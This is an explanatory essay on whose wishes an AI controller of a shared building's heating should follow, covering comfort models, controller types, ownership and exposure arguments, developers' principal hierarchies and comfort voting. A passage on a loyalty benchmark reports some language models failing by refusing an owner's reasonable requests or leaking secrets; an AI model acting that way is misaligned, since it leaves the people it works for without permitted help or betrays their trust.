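# Whose wishes an AI should follow when it controls a shared building

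## How AI controls a shared building and whom it affects

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment keeps the air in a building fresh and at a comfortable temperature. It accounts for roughly 38% of the energy that buildings use worldwide, according to *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026). In large buildings, software runs this equipment, and in some of them AI now chooses the temperatures.

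The people affected by those temperatures seldom agree. One person is cold while a neighbour at the next desk is hot. The firm that runs the equipment wants few complaints, the owner wants low bills, and the electricity utility wants less demand on summer afternoons. The software can hold only one temperature in each part of the building, so it can't satisfy everyone. Deciding whose wishes it should follow is partly an engineering problem and partly a problem of collective choice.

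Engineers began applying AI to building control in the 1990s, when early neural networks went into Japanese air conditioners and electric fans. *Intelligent Building Control Systems for Thermal Comfort and Energy-Efficiency* (Halhoul Merabet, Essaaidi and colleagues, 2021) recounts this history and describes the task as finding the best balance between two conflicting aims, saving energy and keeping people comfortable. That description treats comfort as a single quantity, but people who share a room can disagree about what is comfortable.

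### Zones and setpoints

In a typical office building, a central air handler draws in outdoor air, mixes it with air returning from the rooms, filters the mixture and passes it over coils that heat or cool it. Fans then push the air through ducts to zones, the smallest parts of the building whose temperature the system can set separately. A zone may be a private office, a classroom or an open-plan area with thirty desks. Where the duct enters the zone, a motorised flap called a damper controls the airflow, and a small coil can often reheat the air.

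The setpoint is the target temperature for a zone. A thermostat measures the actual temperature. If the zone is too warm, the damper opens and more cool air flows in. If the zone is too cold, the damper closes to the minimum needed for fresh air, and the coil adds heat. An AI controller usually chooses the setpoint, while simpler electronics move the damper.

People in one zone have to share a temperature because they share one thermostat, one damper and one body of air. A desk by a window may be colder than a desk by a printer, but the equipment cannot heat or cool them separately. People can partly compensate with clothing, whose insulation engineers measure in clo. Light indoor clothing is about 0.5 clo. According to the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE, 2022), each extra 0.1 clo lowers the comfortable temperature by about 0.8 °C. Someone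 dressed to 1.0 clo would therefore be comfortable at a temperature about 4 °C lower than a colleague in light clothing, not counting differences between their bodies.

### Predicting the comfort of a group

The engineer Ole Fanger published the most widely used model of thermal comfort in 1970, after experiments in climate chambers. It estimates the predicted mean vote (PMV), which is the average sensation that a large group would report on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). The model has six inputs: air temperature, the radiant temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. It subtracts the heat that a body would lose if the person were comfortable from the heat that the body produces, then multiplies the result by a factor that shrinks as activity rises. For someone doing office work, a surplus of 10 watts per square metre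 of skin raises the PMV by about half a point.

A second formula of Fanger's converts the PMV into the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD), the share of people likely to feel too warm or too cool:

PPD = 100 − 95 · exp(−0.03353 · PMV⁴ − 0.2179 · PMV²)

At a PMV of 0 the exponential term equals 1, so the formula gives 5%. It gives about 10% at +0.5 or −0.5, about 26% at 1 and about 77% at 2. The figure never falls below 5%, so under this model even an ideal temperature leaves about one person in twenty uncomfortable. The international standard ISO 7730 allows for this by setting a ceiling of 6% for the strictest of its three comfort categories, according to the thermofeel software library's *Predicted Mean Vote (PMV) and Predicted Percentage of Dissatisfied (PPD)*.

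ASHRAE's Standard 55 is the main American rulebook on thermal comfort. Compliance is voluntary unless a law requires it. To comply by the usual method, a designer must keep the PMV between −0.5 and +0.5, prevent local discomforts such as draughts and cold floors, and limit how quickly the temperature changes. The standard defines a satisfactory environment as one that more than 80% of the occupants find satisfactory. An earlier version (ASHRAE 2009) reached the 80% figure by allowing for 10% of people to be dissatisfied with their overall warmth and, on average, another 10% to be dissatisfied because of local discomfort. The 2022 version instead cites field studies in which roughly 80% of occupants were satisfied with conditions inside the PMV band.

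A building can therefore meet the standard while almost one occupant in five is uncomfortable. ASHRAE describes the aim of the 2023 edition as satisfactory conditions for a majority. The standard requires designers to identify any occupants they know the conditions will not satisfy. Its definition of a zone refers to the comfort of a "representative occupant", so someone has to decide who is representative, usually before anyone has moved in.

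People in real buildings report much more dissatisfaction than the formula predicts. Graham, Parkinson and Schiavon (2021), in *Lessons learned from 20 years of CBE's occupant surveys*, analysed more than 90,000 responses from about 900 buildings to an online survey run by the Center for the Built Environment at the University of California, Berkeley. They found that 39% of respondents were dissatisfied with the temperature, and only sound privacy drew more dissatisfaction. This figure is not quite comparable with the PPD, because the survey asks about satisfaction with a workplace in general and the PPD concerns sensation at one moment. Buildings also drift from their setpoints, and people who cannot adjust their surroundings tend to tolerate them less.

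The number of buildings that satisfy at least 80% of their occupants depends heavily on which votes count as satisfied. *Percentage of commercial buildings showing at least 80% occupant satisfied* covers 52,980 occupants of 351 office buildings, who rated their satisfaction with the temperature on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. A third of the buildings pass if votes of −1 ("slightly dissatisfied") and above count as satisfied, but only 2% pass if the cut-off is +1. Standard 55 used −1 until the 2022 addendum changed it to +1.

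In *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models*, Tartarini and Schiavon (2025) compared the PMV's predictions with the sensations people reported in a large international database. The predictions matched about one time in three. For people who felt warm, hot or cold, they matched at most 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the scale's seven points. Fanger designed the model to predict the average sensation of a large group, so poor predictions for individuals don't refute it, but they do make it a poor guide to the five or ten people in one zone.

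The PPD also assumes that only people who vote 2 or 3 points from neutral are dissatisfied. In the same database, 68% of those who felt "slightly warm" wanted to be cooler, and 54% of those who felt "slightly cool" wanted to be warmer. The review *Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings* (2022) advises against using the PPD at all. The model also leaves some people out. ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), the current edition of ISO 7730, applies to healthy men and women and refers designers to a separate standard for people with physical disabilities.

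Predictions of average comfort fail in small groups even when inputs such as clothing are ordinary. *Heart Rate Variability as a Predictive Biomarker of Thermal Comfort* (2020) cites two people in normal business dress for whom no setpoint based on the predicted mean vote (PMV) would be comfortable. More accurate sensors would not help them, because the two people differ in what they find comfortable.

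### Four kinds of controller

The simplest controller is a fixed schedule. The operator, the person or firm that runs the equipment day to day, enters times and setpoints, such as 21 °C from seven in the morning on weekdays and 16 °C at night. Extra rules may start the heating earlier after a cold night. Researchers call this rule-based control and use it as the baseline for newer methods. The schedule reflects the judgement of whoever entered the numbers, and that judgement may be years out of date. *ThermoLLM* (2026) reports an average PMV of −0.479 under rule-based control in one comparison for Chicago in January, just inside the cool edge of the permitted band.

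A predictive controller uses a mathematical model of how the building gains and loses heat. Every few minutes it takes in the weather forecast, the expected occupancy and the price of electricity, calculates the likely results of many possible plans for the coming hours, and picks the plan with the best total score. It carries out the first step, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. It can therefore cool a building before electricity becomes expensive. Comfort is either a limit on the plans or part of the score. The controller in *Distributed Model Predictive Control for Energy and Comfort Optimization in Large Buildings* (2026) includes the PMV of each zone among the quantities it optimises, but it takes parameter values from the ASHRAE and ISO standards and so calculates comfort for a standard person. In *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning*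 (2024), a field test in homes, occupants could complain through a web form, and the researchers received one mild complaint. The calculated PPD averaged 7.2% with predictive control and 8.5% without it, but the calculation assumed that clothing and activity never changed.

A learning controller works out its behaviour by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It tries a setting, receives a score from a formula called the reward function, and gradually shifts towards settings that score well. Anything the formula omits has no influence on what the controller learns. This method needs no hand-built model of the building, but it does need a lot of practice. Developers usually provide that in a simulator, because real occupants would not tolerate months of random temperatures.

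A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to sensor readings, equipment manuals and the building's controls. Unlike the older controllers, it can take a written complaint such as "my feet are freezing" as input and explain a setting in plain words. Of the 15 studies of language models for HVAC control that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, 12 ran only in simulation. They found one programme, Office-in-the-Loop, that had tried such an agent in a real building. Its developers gave heat maps of an office, occupants' comments and sensor data to a language model, which issued setpoints over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks, with people in the loop throughout.

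Commercial practice in 2026 is mostly at the simpler end of this range. Companies sell energy management and control systems to hospitals, shops and hotels. In *Smart Building Systems Are Cutting Energy Waste*, a November 2025 article for the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, Steven Nadel credits AI with making these systems more effective. Predictive and learning controllers are more mature than language models, but Neubauer and colleagues still describe their routine use as limited. They reviewed 66 language-model studies and rated none as ready for industry, three as close and 63 as research only.

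Those ratings cover peer-reviewed work up to March 2026, much of it with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they lag behind the models now on sale and omit vendors' unpublished work. But better models alone would not remove the obstacles the review lists: operators cannot interpret or override an opaque controller, every manufacturer labels its sensors differently, and owners struggle to meet liability and audit requirements.

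### The parties and what they want

Occupants are all the people exposed to the conditions in a building, including tenants, employees, students, patients and visitors. They want to be comfortable and well, and many also want some say over their surroundings. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 541 studies of home heating and identified four recurring tensions. Three of them apply readily to a shared office: personal preference versus negotiation with others, efficiency versus health, and automation versus people's ability to act for themselves.

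The operator wants reliable equipment, few complaints, and a system that staff can understand and correct when it goes wrong. The owner wants low running costs, long-lived equipment and tenants who renew their leases. An employer who rents space wants staff to work well and service charges to stay low. The lease determines whether the owner or the employer pays for energy, and whoever pays has more reason to save it. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as a university does when it owns, runs and works in its buildings.

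The electricity utility wants demand to fall when power is scarce or expensive. It may pay customers to cut or shift their use at such times, which is called demand response. The building's emissions also affect people outside it, who have no control over its heating. According to figures collected by Korus-Du and colleagues, in the world's temperate and colder regions buildings account for about 30% of final energy use and nearly half of that goes to heating, with about 2.4 billion tonnes of direct carbon dioxide emissions and 1.7 billion tonnes of indirect emissions.

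The interests of most of these parties can conflict on a hot afternoon. For example, a utility might offer an owner money to let an office warm from 23 °C to 26 °C between two and five o'clock. If the owner accepts, the owner is paid, the grid gets through the peak, and people who live near a power station may breathe slightly cleaner air. But the occupants are hot, the operator has to answer their complaints, and their employer receives nothing and may lose some of the afternoon's work. A controller that aims only to reduce the owner's costs would always accept the offer.

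### A floor with five occupants

Even without the owner and the utility, the occupants can disagree about what the AI should do. For example, five people might share a single zone on one floor. In their usual clothes, A prefers 20 °C, B 21 °C, C 22 °C, D 24 °C and E 25 °C. Each can enter a preferred temperature in an app, which accepts any figure from 18 to 28 °C. The controller receives only the figures they enter, not their true preferences, and E can enter 28 °C despite preferring 25 °C. The controller must produce one setpoint from the five figures.

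## Who has a claim to direct the system

Suppose A, who is most comfortable at 20 °C, types 19 °C into the app. A wants to stay alert until the end of a long day and thinks cool air will help. A also has a heart condition, and a doctor has advised A to avoid the cold. The temperature the controller chooses will depend on which of these facts it responds to.

A's instruction is to set the temperature to 19 °C. A's intent is the purpose behind that instruction, which is to stay alert. More fresh air or brighter light might serve that purpose without changing the temperature. A's preference is how A ranks the possible settings, with 20 °C at the top. It can differ from the instruction because people exaggerate or guess wrongly how the equipment will respond. A's interest is whatever makes A's life go better, including a healthy heart, whether or not A is thinking about it that afternoon.

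A claim is a demand that other people have a duty to take into account. A may have a claim that the building not endanger A's health, and perhaps a claim to an equal say over the temperature. A would have these claims without ever opening the app, and E has them too. The claim about health obliges whoever decides to weigh A's interests, but only a claim to direct the system makes A one of the people who decide.

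Anthropic trains its language model, Claude, with the help of a long document about how it should behave. That document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), draws similar distinctions. It separates a person's immediate desires from the final goals behind them, the unstated standards that an answer should meet, the person's wellbeing, and their autonomy. For users, autonomy means the right to decide things "within their own life and purview". Decisions about A's heart are within A's purview, but D and E breathe the same air as A, so respect for A's autonomy cannot settle what temperature the system should set.

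### Intent alignment with several people

Research on AI alignment often starts from Paul Christiano's definition in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), which says that an AI is aligned with a person H when it is trying to do what H wants it to do. Researchers now call this intent alignment. The definition covers what the system is trying to do, not how well it succeeds. A controller that sets the temperature to 23 °C because it wrongly believes A prefers that is still aligned with A, although it does its job badly.

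The definition refers to only one person, H. An aligned controller aims for 20 °C if H is A and 25 °C if H is E. Both controllers would be fully intent-aligned, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

Letting H stand for the whole group does not by itself solve the problem, because the five occupants have no joint intent about the temperature until some procedure gives them one, and different procedures give different results. The average of their favourite temperatures is 22.4 °C, for example, while the middle one is 22 °C. H could instead stand for whoever has authority over the thermostat, but then the definition works only after someone has decided who that is. This limits the definition's scope but is not a mistake in it, since Christiano meant it as an account of a system's motives. The authority has to come from outside the definition, and there are four main arguments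 about where.

### Ownership, and who pays

The case for the owner has two premises. The owner bought the controller and the boilers and fans it runs, and owners may use their property as they wish, within the law and the contracts they have signed. It follows that the controller is the owner's tool, and that the owner's wishes come first when they conflict with an occupant's.

Property rights usually don't extend to other people's bodies. Owning a loudspeaker doesn't entitle anyone to play it at full volume beside a sleeping neighbour, and owning an air conditioner doesn't obviously entitle anyone to chill the people underneath it. A defender of the owner can reply that the occupants agreed to this when they signed a lease or took a job. That is a fair argument for a firm that compared several buildings and negotiated its terms. It is weak for an employee who chose a job and got the building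 with it, and it doesn't apply to a patient who arrived by ambulance and made no such agreement.

The same argument also supports giving tenants some of the owner's control. An owner who lets a floor sells the use of it for a term, and many commercial leases promise heating and cooling during stated hours, sometimes within a stated temperature range. If the owner's argument is right, control over what the lease promises belongs to the tenant for that term.

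A related argument is that whoever pays for the energy under the lease should direct the system. Suppose a warmer summer setpoint would save $1,000 a year. The owner would keep that money under a gross lease, where the rent includes energy, and the tenant firm would keep it under a net lease, where the tenant pays the bills. In either case, the five people on the floor would be warmer and get none of the money. In *A Smart Approach?*, Bremer (2021) similarly says that offices, unlike homes, have no small and well-defined group of people who gain financially from saving energy.

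Leases also give the party who could save energy little reason to do so. Under a net lease, the owner would pay for a better chiller, but the tenant would collect the savings. Under a gross lease, the owner pays the energy bill, so the tenant has no financial reason to close the windows. Whoever pays the bill has a good case for setting a budget. But on a mild day 21 °C and 23 °C may cost about the same, and then the payer has no financial stake in which is chosen.

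### Responsibility

When a pipe freezes or an occupant falls ill, the operator has to explain it to the owner, an inspector or a court. It seems unfair to blame people for things they could not control. So if the operator is held responsible for the building, the operator should have final authority over the software that runs it.

The law on human agents lends some support to this. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is allowed to spend up to $100 on a courier and may have to pay the extra $50 if they spend $150. Such penalties help keep human agents within their authority, but they don't deter software. Some person or firm has to bear the cost of a controller's mistakes, and will reasonably want control in return.

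However, the argument is partly circular. People are usually held responsible for what they control, so the operator's responsibility comes partly from having control and cannot also justify it. If the owner let occupants choose the setpoint, nobody would blame the operator for their choice. The best reply is that some duties cannot be transferred to occupants, because only someone who can see how the whole plant is running can prevent a frozen pipe or an overloaded chiller.

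That reply justifies letting the operator refuse settings that would damage the equipment or hurt someone, but not letting the operator choose between 21 °C and 24 °C, when neither would do any damage. The operator's incentives are a poor guide to that choice because the operator answers for complaints, and some people suffer without complaining.

### Exposure

The temperature of a room directly affects the people in it, and they can escape it only by leaving. Many political philosophers hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests, a view called the all-affected principle. On this view, occupants should have a say in the temperature setting, regardless of who owns the thermostat.

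Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) showed that the principle is hard to apply because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who decides. If only A and B choose, the room will be cold and E will suffer, but if only D and E choose, it will be warm and A will suffer. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any available option might affect. This makes the electorate enormous, since almost any agenda includes some option that could affect distant people. Where such an electorate is impractical, a smaller group could decide instead, with limits on what it may decide or compensation for those left out.

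In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it. People with equal stakes get equal votes, and people with tiny stakes get almost no say, so everyone can be included without giving a distant stranger as much power as A. Under this rule, if A spends 40 hours a week on the floor, E spends 10, and they differ in no other way, A's vote should count four times as much as E's.

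People's stakes in a building depend on more than the hours they spend there. A heart condition, for example, can raise someone's stake, but by an amount that is harder to measure than hours. If the system asks people how much they care, they have a reason to exaggerate, and if it looks at how much they would pay, it favours the rich. Giving everyone equal weight is also inaccurate, but nobody can gain influence by overstating a need, and nobody has to disclose an illness to receive that weight.

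A deeper objection is that being affected by a decision may not give a person any say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four men, but they should have no vote on it. Defenders of the all-affected principle can reply that she has a prior right to decide whom she marries. No occupant has a comparable right over air that other people breathe, and it is doubtful that an owner does. Still, Nozick's example shows that the principle needs some account of which decisions already belong to someone.

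Giving occupants a say is also practical, because they will act whether or not they are given one. Bremer interviewed building and energy experts at Lancaster University and learned that cold workers commonly find ways around the automation. One engineer said the most important step towards saving energy on campus would be for people to stop using electric heaters. Another pointed out that occupants leave windows open and complain, and so have "huge control even though the engineer might not think" so. Bremer worries that automation takes decisions that people used to make themselves, often together, and hands them to an algorithm. Workers do not necessarily object to this. In a 2015 survey that Bremer cites, people wanted less automation when thinking about comfort and more when thinking about energy, but they wanted neither fully manual nor fully automatic control.

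### Harm to people outside

Some of the harm from a building's emissions and its strain on the power grid falls on people who will never enter it. If nobody may harm others merely for their own comfort or profit, then these outsiders have a claim against both the owner and the occupants, even when the owner and occupants agree with each other.

Each floor contributes very little to the world's emissions, but together all floors cause a large share of them. This weakens an occupant's argument that a degree of warmth harms no identifiable person. The occupant would have a stronger argument if the price of energy included all the damage it does, because anyone who paid the bill would then have covered the harm and could choose any temperature in good conscience. Actual prices often fall short. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *You Can't Just Automate It* that the price of household electricity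 in Taiwan, for example, has often been below even the cost of supplying it.

The argument also assumes that making occupants less comfortable would reduce the harm. Bremer doubts that it always does. Sensors, computers and data storage use energy, and a worker with a heater under the desk can undo part of the saving. Predictions of savings may also be wrong. Bremer cites a study of 62 non-domestic buildings in the United Kingdom, which used on average 34% more energy than their designers had predicted. An owner should check that a hotter room would reduce the harm before asking A to sit in one for the sake of the climate.

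People outside the building cannot choose its settings, and nobody inside clearly represents them. The utility knows when the grid is under strain, but it also has its own costs to consider, and people who work in a building enrolled in its programme may never have consented to it. Laws, energy taxes and emission limits are better suited to protecting outsiders because they narrow the range of settings without giving any outside party control of the room.

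### Five difficult cases

A night cleaner arrives at eight, when the schedule has let the floor cool to 16 °C. The cleaner works for a contractor and has no lease, no duty to run the equipment and probably no login for the app. The cleaner therefore has no claim based on ownership or responsibility, but has almost all the weight based on exposure, since nobody else is on the floor. However, heating thirty desks for one person is wasteful, and somebody mopping floors may be comfortable at a temperature too cold for typing. The cleaner has a strong claim to a say, but the right temperature may still be well below 22 °C.

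A visitor who spends an hour in the building for a sales meeting has a small stake in how it is run, but an ill visitor to a clinic may have a large one. Neither can take part in a decision that occupants made last month, so visitors' claim is mostly that whoever makes the decision should consider them in advance.

An infant in a nursery gives no instructions and has no intent about the thermostat, so intent alignment gives the AI nothing to follow. The infant's interest in the temperature is still as strong as anyone's, because babies regulate their body temperature poorly. An adult has to act for the infant, and should be someone who checks how the infant is doing. A system that only counted preferences entered in an app would miss both the infant's interest and what the adult notices. One mother in the study by Hong and colleagues checked how tightly her children had wrapped themselves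 in their blankets before bed, and raised the air conditioner to about 26 °C if they seemed cold.

The arguments over who should control the temperature are most evenly balanced when the landlord pays for a tenant's heat. The tenant lives with the temperature but can leave a window open in January without paying for the lost heat. Letting the landlord choose the temperature would put the landlord's money ahead of the tenant's health. Letting the tenant choose without limit would do the opposite and also increase emissions. Letting the tenant choose freely within a range would respect both interests, although someone would still have to set the range.

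The last case is a leaseholder who has gone abroad. If the flat is empty, the leaseholder cares about the energy bill and preventing damage to the pipes, but not about comfort. If a subtenant lives there, the temperature affects the subtenant's comfort. But smart thermostats usually obey the account holder, who may well be the leaseholder, so a system that strictly follows its registered user may heat the subtenant's home according to the wishes of someone who isn't there to feel it.

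### Where AI developers place a person in the room

A building agent that runs on a general-purpose language model inherits its developer's ranking of who may give it instructions. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues use "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, as distinct from people whose interests it should merely take into account. The principals are Anthropic, the companies that build products on Claude, and the users who write to it. The constitution calls these companies "operators", but "deployers" is clearer here because "operators" could be mistaken for the people who run the building.

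Anthropic usually gets the most trust, then deployers, then users. Askell and colleagues justify this order by each party's role, responsibility and accountability, which is a version of the responsibility argument. The order is not strict. Deployers can widen or narrow what users may change, but they cannot remove some user entitlements, and a deployer that asks for clearly harmful behaviour loses trust.

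Suppose a management firm deploys a building agent based on Claude. An occupant who chats with it is a user, and so a principal, but the night cleaner, who has no access to it, is not. Claude should still care about the cleaner's wellbeing, but it has no duty to represent the cleaner. Askell and colleagues give the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it.

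A person's status depends on their role in the conversation, and the firm designs the conversation. If A types "19 °C, please" into a chat window, A is a principal making a request. If the app stores A's figure in a table that the agent later reads, the figure is what the constitution calls a conversational input, and Claude should treat any instruction in it as information, not as a command. A's physical situation is the same in both designs. If all five occupants use the chat window, they have the same role, so Claude cannot use a ranking of roles to choose between A and E.

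The *Model Spec* (2025), a comparable document from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls the company's assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". Every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher-level one when two conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to mock them. The model should generally do so, because the rule against abuse is a default that users can set aside. Neither users nor developers can set aside the rule against helping to make a bomb. Defaults that users can set aside suit requests that affect only the person making them, such as a request to be mocked. But an occupant who asks for 19 °C also changes the temperature for four other people.

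The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care covers people who are merely in the room, because it includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

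Under both companies' rules, a silent occupant is entitled to consideration but not to direct the system. These documents describe intentions. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training does not always achieve them, and they exclude some specialised models from the constitution. A learning controller follows a reward function and does not rank principals.

### Loyal agents

Under agency law, an agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything within the relationship. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to this duty of loyalty. They imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The user never learns about the cheaper offer. A comfort app could fail occupants in the same way, by asking for their wishes while working to meet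 the owner's energy budget.

Agency law also protects third parties, who need to know whom an agent represents. In a building, that would mean telling occupants whom the app represents. Disclosure would not fix the heating, but occupants who know that the app serves the owner can take their complaints elsewhere.

An AI that is loyal to the wrong party can leave everyone else worse off. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested how well 13 language models represent one person while talking to another. In one test, the agent sells a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 but would secretly accept $12,000, and a buyer presses for the lowest price. The agent fails if it reveals the secret, gives way under pressure or hints that the owner is keen to sell. It also fails if it becomes so guarded that it refuses the owner's own reasonable requests. Nine models failed in fewer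 than 20% of trials. Three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing too much. The methods Li and Shi tried for improving loyalty reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers. Newer models may well score differently.

An owner might tell the agent to hold the floor at 26 °C until five and not to mention the utility's payment. If an occupant then writes that the heat is unbearable and asks for 23 °C, an agent that gives way has failed by the standard of the used-car test. That standard makes sense for a car buyer, who can walk away, but the occupant has to stay at work.

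Each occupant could instead have a separate agent. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, designed a protocol for agents with different principals and suggested it could be used for residents' disagreements over heating and cooling, although their demonstrations involved tasks such as editing code and planning a trip. A single principal can settle any conflict between its own agents, but nobody has that authority when the agents answer to several independent principals, who must agree with each other or have agreed beforehand on a policy or an arbiter. If a dispute goes unresolved for too long, the protocol freezes the disputed item and blocks further changes. This is sensible for a computer file, but freezing a thermostat keeps the present temperature setting, so anyone who likes it gains by refusing to agree.

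### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling start from the people an AI system affects rather than its principals. In *A matter of principle? AI alignment as the fair treatment of claims* (2025), they argue that intent alignment and the common formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless are both incomplete, because they give too little guidance when a system's actions affect several parties. They also think both approaches have the wrong kind of justification, because people who have to live with a system's decisions deserve reasons they could accept. When people disagree about values, "this is what the user wanted" is such a reason only for the user. Gabriel and Keeling conclude that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process.

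On the floor with five occupants, A and E will never agree on the best temperature, but they might agree on how to choose one, especially if they do so before they know who will sit by the window. A controller that followed the resulting rule would be aligned in Gabriel and Keeling's sense, even on a day when it set a temperature A disliked. It would be misaligned if it instead followed A's every instruction.

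People can also disagree about which process is fair, and they then seem to need another process to choose one. A, for example, is likely to favour a procedure that suits people who like the cold. Gabriel and Keeling's approach doesn't remove that difficulty, but there are fewer procedures to agree on than daily disputes, and people can judge a procedure without knowing whom it will favour next month. A more practical problem is that no office will go through a long formal process to settle a difference of two degrees, so in most buildings a fair process would have to be modest, such as a rule that occupants approve once a year and can challenge in between.

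### How families decide

Families have long shared thermostats, and their habits give some evidence about whether people can agree first and automate afterwards. Hong and colleagues visited 21 Taiwanese families who used smart or connected devices at home, spending about three hours with each. Families showed the researchers around and drew maps of their devices, and 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12 were interviewed separately. Parents and children then acted out a real disagreement on a storyboard and designed technology that might have helped.

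Every family wanted to avoid wasting energy, but they disagreed about what counted as waste. Fifteen parents mentioned 27 °C as the recommended setting for an air conditioner. In one home, the mother kept to that setting and suspected the children went to their father's room because he kept it at around 22 °C. In another, the husband capped the water heater at 42 °C, the wife raised it to 50 °C in winter, and he turned it back down. Eventually she gave in and got used to adjusting the temperature herself before each shower.

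Automation often gave the advantage to whoever had set it up. Fathers did most of the programming, while mothers more often noticed when a schedule no longer suited a child and corrected it by hand. One father sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife could not turn on the lights by voice in the morning, and she thought the voice assistant was broken. He said the best way to handle disagreements was "no communication". In another family, the assistant understood the eight-year-old son best and the mother worst, so she asked him to give commands for her.

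In a study by Hong and colleagues, a mother they call Nicole asked, "When everyone wants to control the same device, who should it listen to?" She thought technology could do no more than help, and that the family first had to agree on matters such as what temperature is comfortable and whether children may decide for their own rooms. The researchers, however, would rather keep settings open to challenge than have a family settle them once and program the result. They found broad agreement about thrift but lasting disagreement about comfort, safety and enjoyment, and they think some of that disagreement is healthy. They propose that the system show whose comfort a cooling rule serves, and who made an override and why. Defaults would lapse unless the family renewed them.

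The families were mostly well-off and from northern Taiwan, and all had heterosexual parents, so other households may negotiate differently. An office differs even more, because its occupants know less about each other's needs and are less free to complain. Parents know which child kicks off the blankets, and children can tell their mother that she is wasteful too, as two did, but few employees would criticize the person who signs the lease that way. Displaying whose comfort a setting serves could also embarrass A by revealing the heart condition to colleagues. Defaults that expire would be easier to use in an office, since nobody has to complain or explain. If the setpoint expired every three months, somebody would have to ask the current occupants, including any who had arrived since the last time.

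## What comfort votes measure and who casts them

Occupants' answers depend on the question. "I am cold" reports a sensation. "Make it warmer" expresses a preference, or a wish for change. "This is fine" means the temperature is acceptable, whether or not it is ideal.

One person's answers to these questions can suggest different actions. Suppose the floor with five occupants is at 22 °C. D, who likes 24 °C, feels slightly cool and would like more heat, but could happily work there all day. A, who likes 20 °C, has just come in from a hot street and feels warm, but wants no change because the feeling will pass in ten minutes. A survey of sensations would record one cool person and one warm one, but a survey of acceptability would give the operator no reason to change the temperature.

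People in real buildings can also be satisfied with a temperature that doesn't feel neutral to them. *Thermovote* (Erickson and Cerpa, 2012) found that 80% of people surveyed in a university laboratory were satisfied with the temperature, although no more than 53% felt neutral. Things besides heat also affect whether people find a temperature acceptable. *Current trends and future directions for addressing multi-domain occupant demands* (Martinez-Alcaraz, de la Barra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people with a view outside are more willing to accept a warm room.

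Many research systems ask occupants how hot or cold they feel, often on ASHRAE's seven-point scale, and then assume that everyone wants to feel neutral. Asking whether occupants want to be warmer or cooler would show more directly which way to move the setpoint, and asking whether they find the temperature acceptable would show whether a move is worth making.

The app on the floor with five occupants has people enter a temperature instead, and people are not good at naming the temperature they find comfortable. Erickson and Cerpa asked people for that temperature and compared their answers with the temperatures at which they were actually comfortable. The typical error was 3.8 °F, or about 2.1 °C. Someone who enters 20 °C in good faith might be happiest at 22 °C.

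People also use temperature buttons to complain about other things. Baker and Hoyt (2016), in *Control for the People*, analysed clicks on Comfy, an office app sold by their employer, Building Robotics. Users choose "Warm My Space", "Cool My Space" or "I Am Comfy". In meeting rooms, requests for cooling far outnumbered requests for warmth, and Baker and Hoyt suspect that some people wanted fresh air. *Occupants’ Interaction With an Occupant Voting System* (2021) describes TiAQ, a panel with buttons for "Too Cold", "Too Warm", "Draught", "Stuffy" and "Fine". People pressed "Stuffy" for smells, humid air and even dry air, and some who pressed "Draught" were probably just cold.

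### From a button press to a new setpoint

Thermovote, which Erickson and Cerpa built at the University of California, Merced, converts how warm or cool people feel into temperatures. Before voting, an occupant logs in to the app through the university, and a researcher checks that the occupant works in the room. An occupant who feels cool then taps "cool", which counts as −2.

Every ten minutes, the software averages each person's latest vote. Anyone who voted earlier that day but not in the last ten minutes counts as 0, or neutral. If one person votes −2 and the other four occupants voted that morning but are now silent, the average is −2 ÷ 5 = −0.4.

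The software then uses Fanger's formula to calculate a change in temperature that would cancel this average:

PMV(air temperature + change) + average vote = 0

Erickson and Cerpa print the equation twice with opposite signs, and this is the version that warms a cold room. If the formula gives a PMV of 0 at 22 °C, the new temperature has to raise it to +0.4. How many degrees this takes depends on the formula's other inputs, such as clothing and activity. As a rough guide, Lam, Yuan and Wang (2014), in *An Occupant-participatory Approach for Thermal Comfort Enhancement and Energy Conservation in Buildings*, allow 3.5 °C per point on the scale. At that rate, E's vote would raise the setpoint by 1.4 °C, to 23.4 °C.

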